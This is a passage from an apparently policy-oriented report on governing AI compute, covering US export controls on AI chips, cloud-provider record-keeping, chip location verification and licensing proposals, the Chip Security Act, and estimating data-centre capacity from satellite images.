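In the Hsu case, a registry would have given investigators the serial numbers of the chips he bought and a declared address for each, so an empty building at that address would have exposed him. But shipping papers already require a true description and destination, and he falsified those, so he might have lied to a registry too.

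BIS has tried to make sellers do some of the checking. Its May 2025 guidance, summarised in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), lists warning signs, such as a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it is buying, or a cloud provider that can't confirm that its users are not Chinese companies. The guidance also recommends extra scrutiny of sites with more than 10 megawatts for servers containing advanced chips, which is enough to run about 8,000 H100s by Sastry and colleagues' power figures. These checks cost little, and a seller who ignores an obvious warning risks prosecution, because American export law treats awareness of a "high probability" of a violation as knowledge.

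Legal sales to China have since made smuggling harder to detect. In January 2026 BIS (2026) began to consider applications to export some AI chips there case by case, instead of refusing them. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so it qualifies. An H200 in a Chinese data centre is therefore no longer proof of smuggling, and an investigator would need its serial number and the export licence to tell whether it was sold legally.

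The Chinese buyer must also check its customers and keep blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS is relying on a company outside the United States to police that company's customers.

### What a cloud provider can see

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider keeps the machines in its own buildings and gives the developer access over the internet. The chips stay at the location listed in the registry while the developer uses their computing power.

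The provider knows a good deal about its customer:

- the name on the contract and who pays the bill, although a shell company or reseller may stand in between;
- how many chips of which type the customer uses, and for how many hours;
- how the network connects them, since training a large model needs fast links among thousands of chips, while many small inference jobs do not.

A cloud provider normally can't see a customer's code, training data or purpose, because customers encrypt their data and contracts forbid the provider to look inside the machines they rent. The provider may suspect from the size and regularity of a job that it is a training run, but cannot tell whether the result will be a chatbot, a weather model or a system for finding software vulnerabilities.

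A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's training compute from billing records alone. Suppose a customer rents 16,384 H100s for 68 days, the estimated length of Llama's training run based on Meta's figures, for a total of 26.7 million chip-hours. At the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the customer could have done at most 9.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York but well above the European threshold of 10^25. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed and raises the limit to 1.9 × 10^26. In either case, the actual figure is probably less than half the limit. The provider could therefore tell a regulator with confidence that a customer with a tenth as many chip-hours had not crossed 10^26, but it would have to ask this customer whether it had.

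Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks against money laundering. Providers would secure the models and hardware in their care, keep records for the authorities, verify some facts about what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. They could keep these records using information they already collect for billing. Verification is harder because it requires either the customer's cooperation or technical methods that reveal something about a workload without exposing it.

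The scheme depends on the provider and the developer being different companies, so it suits developers that rent computing power, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google trains its models on its own chips, so no independent party would hold the records. A customer can also spread its work over several providers so that its account with each looks ordinary. A central authority would therefore have to combine the providers' reports.

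The Commerce Department proposed two rules along these lines in 2024. In January it proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. In September BIS proposed quarterly reports from companies whose training runs or clusters exceeded the main thresholds in Biden's executive order. Neither appears to have become a final rule. Trump revoked the order on which the September proposal was based, but the identity checks were based on an earlier order that he had signed himself in January 2021.

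### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting computing power became a way around export controls. From October 2023, American rules barred the sale of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were delivered, but did not clearly forbid renting chips to them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and how data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. Renting was more attractive than smuggling because customers could do it openly.

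BIS closed part of the gap in May 2026. It confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to receive advanced chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The guidance let data centres keep running the chips they already had (The Next Web, *US moves to close the loophole*).

The next rule addressed rented access. On 15 November BIS (2026) announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries, and it took effect on 19 November.

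The main provision of the BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share resources and workloads. The limit also applies when the use of chips changes after delivery.

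Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, they would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit is far below what frontier training needs, but is enough for small models, research and a modest inference service.

Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 4,000 H200s in 2025 and has so far served local banks. If a Chinese developer now asks to rent 500 of them, the rental totals 7.9 million TPP and needs no licence. If the developer asks for 2,000, the total is almost 32 million, and the operator must apply to BIS for a licence before agreeing, even though the chips have been in Malaysia for over a year. An operator that already provided this much computing power before the rule appeared has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Without one, it risks losing access to future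 exports.

Suppliers, as well as operators, must check customers. Suppliers must keep records of the foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the operator refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn recipients about the licence requirement even when a sale needs no licence.

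The rule requires a licence, whoever the final customer is, for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

This requires data centres abroad to check their customers, much as the Commerce Department proposed for American cloud providers in 2024, but the checks are narrower. Operators must find out who owns their customers, but nobody has to report what those customers train unless a restricted company is involved.

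One exemption depends on what the chips compute. Chinese companies can exceed the rental limit if they use the chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The same chips can also train a language model. An operator that can't see its customer's code has to trust what the customer says, look for indirect signs or demand the right to inspect the work.

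Chinese developers could also split their rentals among several operators. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of twenty unrelated operators has 14,000 in total, and each operator is under the limit. If the company trained one model across all the sites, BIS could argue that the sites were linked, but no operator would see the whole arrangement. Slow connections between the sites would make such a run difficult, though the chips would still be useful for experiments and inference.

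The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such services (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS now claims that large-scale renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which a court may find hard to reconcile with the earlier advice. The more cautious part of the rule, which regulates the hardware and how its holder uses it, is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a general claim over computing services.

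The rule also abolished a scheme that was closer to a data-centre audit than any of the rule's own provisions. In 2024 BIS had offered foreign data centres a special status that made importing chips easier. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that in return they might have to accept on-site inspections by American officials and limits on the computing power they sold to countries of concern. The new rule relies instead on licences, records and the fear of losing supplies.

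### Megaspeed

On 23 November, eight days after the government announced the rule, BIS placed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, a register of organisations that may not receive American-controlled goods without a licence. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was one of the region's large buyers of Nvidia processors and an official Nvidia cloud partner. Revell (2026) reported the decision for Fox Business in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*.

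The notice cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced computing products to unauthorised users. It does not name the products or the recipients, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS will generally refuse licence applications for the seven companies. A committee of government departments decides such listings based on its judgement of risk, and does not need a conviction. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Apex Enterprise Solutions, another of the seven, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which calls the listing a mistake and plans to challenge it, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

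The case moved slowly. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) gives the dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Investigators opened the inquiry in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, and the government blacklisted Megaspeed seventeen months later. A registry would have given officials the sales records at once, but it could not have shown who was using the chips remotely or sped up the government's decision.

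Officials and outside experts disagreed about which chips the listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it lacks the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. BIS takes the same view, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The remaining doubt concerns less powerful chips, so the question is probably settled for frontier training.

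### What stricter enforcement could change

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much such measures matter. The research firm compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. It works through two policies:

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
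|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud companies | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement: Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws licences for H200 sales to China | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Without strict enforcement, the 2027 gap in the second scenario would be 6x. Strict enforcement would double it, which means halving the computing power Chinese companies can use if the American total is the same either way. Rhodium's figures imply that about half of China's computing power in 2027 would come through channels that Washington could close. That is a large effect for a policy that relies on paperwork and customer checks, and it assumes that enforcement works.

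In Rhodium's projections for 2030, China's own chip production matters about as much as American policy. The gap is 5x if the US enforces controls strictly and Chinese production is strong, and also 5x if the US follows the transactional policy and Chinese production is weak. Rhodium considers a muddled course between the two policies most likely. Its figures are also uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling there is, so the effect of stopping it can't be calculated precisely.

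### Tracking chips for safety

A safety regulator could use many of the checks and reporting duties that export controls have created. Foundries already have to identify the designers they work for, sellers have to ask who will use their chips, and data centres in several countries are starting to report what they hold. The November rule shows that a government can extend such duties to rented computing power within days, at least where it controls the supply of chips.

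Export controls, however, sort customers by nationality, while a safety rule would have to cover anyone who trains a powerful model. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute are mostly outside the controls. They can buy chips at home without a licence, and even in the five high-risk countries their shipments only need reporting. A registry designed to stop diversion to China could therefore record every chip it was meant to cover and still contain no information about the sites where most frontier training takes place.

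Speed also matters more for safety regulation than for export controls. An export control can work gradually over several years, even if an investigation takes two years. A regulator that wants to attach conditions to a training run as long as Llama's would have to learn of it within weeks.

Far less leakage would also be enough to undermine a cap on training than to undermine export controls. If 290,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which is Juniewicz's low estimate, export controls would have partly succeeded, since China would have obtained many more without them. But a single owner who gathered that many chips on one site and matched Meta's efficiency could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days. This is a worst case, since smuggled chips probably have many different owners, but the authority enforcing a cap would need some way to rule it out.

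Cooperation could make tracking chips for safety easier than experience with export controls suggests. China has no reason to help the United States find smuggled chips, but if both countries agreed to limit training, each would have a reason to declare its chips in return for the other's declaration. American sales records will never be enough to track all chips, because they don't cover the AI chips that Huawei and other Chinese firms make, and only China can supply production figures for those.

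## Controls built into the chips

Sales records and customer checks show who bought a chip, but not where it is a year later or what it is used for. Some engineers and legislators want chips to supply this information, or to stop working when their owners break a rule. A chip could send signed replies that show roughly where it is, run only while it holds a valid licence, or limit how its owner uses it for training. Location checks need little more than software, and early versions exist. Licences and limits on use need better-protected hardware, which no chip maker appears to sell yet.

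### Measuring distance by delay

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip whose owner may be cheating. Satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. They are also easy to fake, which can cost as little as $200 according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper recommends locating the chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message.

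A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored in it and sends the result back. This is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about itself. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply.

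No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most ½ × 0.010 × 300,000 = 1,500 km away. Light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually shorter, since cables bend and equipment along the way delays the signal.

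The 1,500 km limit applies regardless of what equipment the owner uses. Tighter estimates depend on assumptions about the network, so an owner with an unusually fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. The chip could still be in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or several other countries, and the regulator would need replies to other landmarks to narrow this down. The test is much harder near a border. A landmark in Hanoi, about 140 km from China, could rule China out only if the reply arrived in less than a millisecond.

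A long delay doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because its owner can always slow the reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point and also shows that precision depends on having landmarks nearby. It located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km, but an older V100, whose nearest landmark was farther away, only to within 298 km. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not two data centres in the same city. Small variations in network traffic can easily add a tenth of a millisecond of delay, which corresponds to 15 km.

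A correct location also says nothing about who is renting the chip.

### Proving which chip replied

The measurement is useful only if the reply comes from the right chip. If somebody extracted a chip's secret key, a decoy could answer from the approved address while the real chip ran elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design its current protection to withstand advanced attackers with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each chip by its small manufacturing differences, which would be harder to copy than a key.

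The researchers tested the idea on 24 rented H200s. The parts of each chip raced to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reached it formed a fingerprint. A starting number, called a seed, changed the race so that an owner could not reuse old answers. Each chip ran the test ten times with each of two seeds. Comparing a new fingerprint with the recorded ones identified the right chip in 98.8% of cases. When the researchers took two new fingerprints and used the better match, they identified the right chip every time.

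Twenty-four chips is a very small sample, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable when a chip moves or its temperature changes. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because each run took about 2.9 seconds and a variation of 1% would be 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to a distance error of more than 4,000 km. The current test could help to confirm a chip's identity, but its running time would have to be extremely regular before anyone could use the same reply to measure distance.

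### From prototype to product

Location checks are cheap compared with the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the approach, reports that a small team of general software engineers built a working prototype for the H100 in a few weeks with readily available software. The prototype shows that the basic exchange works, but not that it would be reliable across millions of chips whose owners have a reason to cheat.

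Chips can't respond to checks during shipping or storage, so a smuggler can divert them before the first check. A registry would help reveal such losses. IAPS also suggests looking for chips that stop reporting or whose response times suddenly change, though a new network connection could also change response times.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which is software that data-centre operators install on their servers to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and faults. Nvidia describes the installed program as read-only and has published its code so that customers can see what it collects. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country chips were in. Nvidia's technical introduction does not describe a delay measurement, but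 Avellar and Grunewald report that the company is developing one. It would use Nvidia's own servers and would first appear on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require some foreign AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia gave no starting date. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with the 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

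Smugglers have no reason to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled stock by itself. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the server maker Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Fleet Intelligence would have helped only if somebody had known that those servers should be reporting and had asked why they weren't.

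### A licence to run

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid, renewable licence. The chip can check the licence without an internet connection, so its owner can't avoid the check by disconnecting it. The process would have four steps:

1. The maker stores a unique identity in the chip, along with the public key it needs to recognise the licensing authority's signature.
2. The authority issues a signed licence for that chip, which allows a certain number of days or operations.
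3. The operator loads the licence. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

An owner who blocks the signal in a location scheme can keep using the chip, but a chip that needs a licence eventually stops working without a new one. The authority could also calculate the most computing its licences allowed. At peak 16-bit speed, an H100 can do about 2.5 × 10^21 operations in 30 days, so a developer would need almost 4,000 monthly licences to reach the EU threshold of 10^25. The authority still wouldn't know whether those chips had trained one large model or served customers.

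With 90-day licences, a smuggler who obtained 16,384 freshly licensed H100s could complete a training run as long as Llama's, an estimated 68 days, before any licence expired. Weekly licences would prevent this, but a fault at the authority could then shut down lawful data centres within days.

Offline licensing needs more protection than location checks do. The chip must have a clock or counter that its owner can't reset, and its software must refuse to run without the licence check. The authority must also guard its signing key, since a thief could use it to issue valid licences. Other products already use parts of this idea. IAPS mentions printers that reject cartridges from another region, and mobile networks that refuse phones on a list of stolen devices. These precedents show that the principle works commercially, but not that it would withstand attackers willing to spend millions of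 dollars. No public test of offline licensing on AI chips appears to exist.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, has supported the idea since at least 2025. Reuters reported that year that he planned a bill requiring regulators to write rules on tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which covers location but not licensing. According to Infobae, he intends to propose compulsory licences in a separate bill in 2027.

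### Enforcing rules on use

A licence limits how long a chip runs. Other proposals would limit what its owner can do with it, for example by allowing inference but preventing large training runs.

One such control is to limit the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group of 128 H100s has more than enough memory to run a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, and the text the model produces is small enough to send over a slow link. To train a model together, however, the groups would have to exchange updates to all its parameters over these slow links at every step.

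Llama's corrections would be about as large as its parameters, 810 gigabytes. Sending them once over a link of one gigabit per second would take 1.8 hours, and sending them for all 1.2 million steps would take almost 250 years. A single group could train without using the outside link, but at 40% utilisation it would need more than six years to do 10^25 operations.

These figures assume that developers keep training as Meta did, but they could compress the corrections or exchange them less often. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training, which uses chips at several sites to train one model, makes such limits harder to design. Reinforcement learning is another difficulty because much of its compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. Many separate groups could do that part and send only text to the group that updates the model.

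Scher and Thiergart think that operators could introduce the limits with minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would not need to see the developer's code. Inspectors would need access to the building, though, to check that nobody had added a faster cable. They would need less access if the chips accepted connections only from approved partners.

Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), in 2024 and developed it further in 2025. It places a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The processor could control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, or save snapshots of the AI chip's memory as evidence of what it computed. The design is "flexible" because the parties to an agreement could change the rules without replacing the hardware.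 For example, they might at first require only a record of large training runs, and later require approval before such a run could start.

FlexHEG could therefore distinguish between uses that a licensing scheme would treat the same. But developers would have to let a device they don't fully control read the memory that contains their models, so they would need strong assurance that the device could not leak the models. An error in the device could also stop a legitimate training run.

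Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. That period has passed, and there appears to be no published prototype result. FlexHEG remains a research proposal, but the delay does not show that the design is impossible, because the estimate assumed that somebody would fund and build it.

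### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported chips. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga were among the sponsors of a matching House bill (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the House bill in March 2026 (Avellar and Grunewald). The Senate then added its version to the annual defence bill (Mondaq).

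The House and Senate have to agree on a final defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, accepted the chip measure on 3 December 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). By 4 December, the negotiators had not released the text, and Congress had not passed it. The measure will probably become law, because the defence bill has passed every year for half a century. However, the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure in November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), and in 2025 Nvidia's lobbying got another chip measure removed from the annual defence bill.

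Eastland reports that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae adds that inspections or sworn statements by companies could also satisfy the requirement. An exporter might therefore comply without building anything into its chips, unless the Commerce Department's rules require it. A draft of the House bill, published by the House Rules Committee, would also make licence holders report credible information that a chip is not at its authorised location.

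The Act does not create a power to shut off chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis, found that a draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left performance limits and the collection of operating data to a later study. The location requirement covers only chips sent abroad, so it would miss most frontier training, as the export controls do.

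In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia has decided to make some customers use Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that reporting a location is feasible when owners cooperate. It is still unclear whether the method would work if owners did not cooperate.

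### The dispute over back doors

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors, or hidden ways into a system, in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation, and Chinese officials appear to have published no technical evidence for it. They had other reasons to object to American proposals to track chips, since tracking would expose smuggled chips and distrust of Nvidia helps Chinese chip makers.

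Nvidia argues that hackers or a hostile government could exploit a function that lets an authority disable a chip. Every chip of that design would have the same weakness, including those in hospitals and banks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the same objection to location checks, which it expects to create new vulnerabilities in the systems that depend on the chips.

Supporters of the Act reply that reporting a location is different from shutting down a chip. IAPS says its method would let owners prove roughly where their chips are, but would not let outsiders monitor the chips without the owners' cooperation. The campaign group CAIS Action Fund argues that adding a location check would be a small change because chips already transmit data on temperature and power use. Fleet Intelligence supports the distinction between reporting and shutdown, since it monitors chips but cannot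 disable them or alter their behaviour, according to TechSpot.

This is a good reply to the objection to location checks, provided that the new software is secure. It does not answer the objection to licensing or FlexHEG, which depend on being able to stop a chip. Foreign buyers also have some reason to fear that tracking will lead to shut-off powers. Foster's original plan included both tracking and shut-off powers, and IAPS lists disabling chips whose location the regulator can't verify as a possible next step.

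Foreign customers' concerns about security and privacy could cost American companies sales. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the industry group ITI warns that allies already have such concerns about American technology, though it considers them unfounded. It particularly objects to a version of the bill that mentions "workload verification methods", because customers might conclude that the US government wanted to know what they were computing. According to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, earlier proposals for kill switches and built-in geographical limits stalled or were weakened after industry objected to their cost, reliability and effect on foreign sales.

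A publicly disclosed shut-off function with published rules would remove the secrecy that makes a back door objectionable, but buyers would still have to trust whoever controlled it. This is a particular problem between rival states.

### Chips already sold

How soon these controls could cover most chips depends on whether they need new hardware. Location checks could in principle work on some chips already in use, because the H100 prototype relied on functions the chip already had. However, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor H100s and H200s but cannot cryptographically confirm their identity. Owners also have to install any updates themselves.

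Older chips will not wear out quickly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware failures. If that rate stayed constant, almost 98% of chips would still work after five years. Owners may retire them earlier because newer chips use less electricity per operation, but a retired chip can go to a second owner.

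Chips without controls would lose their share of the world's computing power faster than they went out of use. Suppose that from a certain date every new chip had a control and total computing power doubled each year. Even if all the old chips stayed in use, their share would fall to an eighth after three years, which would be real progress for export controls.

A cap on training, however, depends on the absolute amount of computing power outside the system. Three years after the change, 16,384 old H100s could still perform a training run as large as Llama's in about 68 days, and better algorithms would probably let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Adding FlexHEG processors to old servers could shrink this reserve, but technicians would need physical access to each machine, so they could reach only the chips that owners had declared or investigators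 had found.

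## Finding data centres that nobody declared

Registries, location checks and inspections only cover chips that an authority already knows about. Analysts can look for an undeclared site by searching satellite images for the building and its cooling plant, tracing its electricity and purchases, or getting information from people who work there. Satellite images are good at revealing sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts if the owner has not tried to hide them, but they are unreliable for smaller sites. There is little public evidence on how well any method would work against a government hiding a large site.

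### What a large site gives away

The largest AI data centres are practically impossible to hide. Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, will occupy a plot larger than 450 football pitches, cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Much smaller sites are also recognisable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

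- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building;
- backup generators, usually a row of diesel units along one side;
- a substation, where the site connects to the grid.

The search usually begins with a hint. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI looked through satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with likely buildings on it. The buildings matched those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show roughly when builders clear land and finish roofs, but analysts need commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or finer to count cooling fans.

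Paper records provide some of the missing information. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators and their power. But many countries publish no such documents, and an owner hiding a data centre would not apply for a permit.

Heat can show whether a finished building is in use. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres reveal when a site's cooling starts, often days or weeks before any announcement. SatVu sells these images, and its claim concerns buildings its customers already know about. Smelters and paper mills also give off heat, so a warm roof would not identify an unknown building as a data centre.

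### From fans to chips

Cooling equipment has to remove the heat that the servers produce, so its size indicates how much electricity they can use. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of the fans predict a unit's capacity well. It then makes two calculations:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

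number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electricity that the servers and network use, excluding what cooling and other building equipment use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's total power is up to 1.2 times its IT power, and that its cooling capacity lies between the two. The building's IT power is therefore between about 175 and 210 megawatts. If it held only AI chips rated at one kilowatt, each needing another 0.74 kilowatts for the rest of the server and shared equipment, it would hold 100,000 to 120,000 of them.

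The second calculation depends on knowing which chips are inside. When nobody has disclosed them, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was buying one quarter earlier and assumes the building contains those. This is reasonable for a large company with a known supplier, but it would not work for an owner who bought smuggled chips through shell companies.

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Based on product specifications alone, the model could be wrong by a factor of two.

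Misidentified equipment can cause far larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which was clearly too much for its size. Using several sources helps catch such mistakes. For Stargate Abilene, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

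An estimate that is off by 40% is good enough to judge whether a building could train a frontier model, but not to enforce a limit of 10,000 chips on an owner who may have 12,000. An authority can use satellite images to choose which buildings to inspect, but somebody has to go inside to count the chips.

### The sites that outsiders know about

In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Among the sites for which Epoch AI also gives computing power, the table lists the four with the most IT power, along with a large Chinese site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column shows computing power divided by IT power.

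| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

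New Carlisle draws the most electricity but ranks third in computing power, because its chips do less computation per watt than those in Memphis or Abilene. Epoch AI has put Colossus 2 at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a third more than the figure in the table. Even for one of the best-studied sites in the world, the estimate depends on the date and on which chips the analyst counts.

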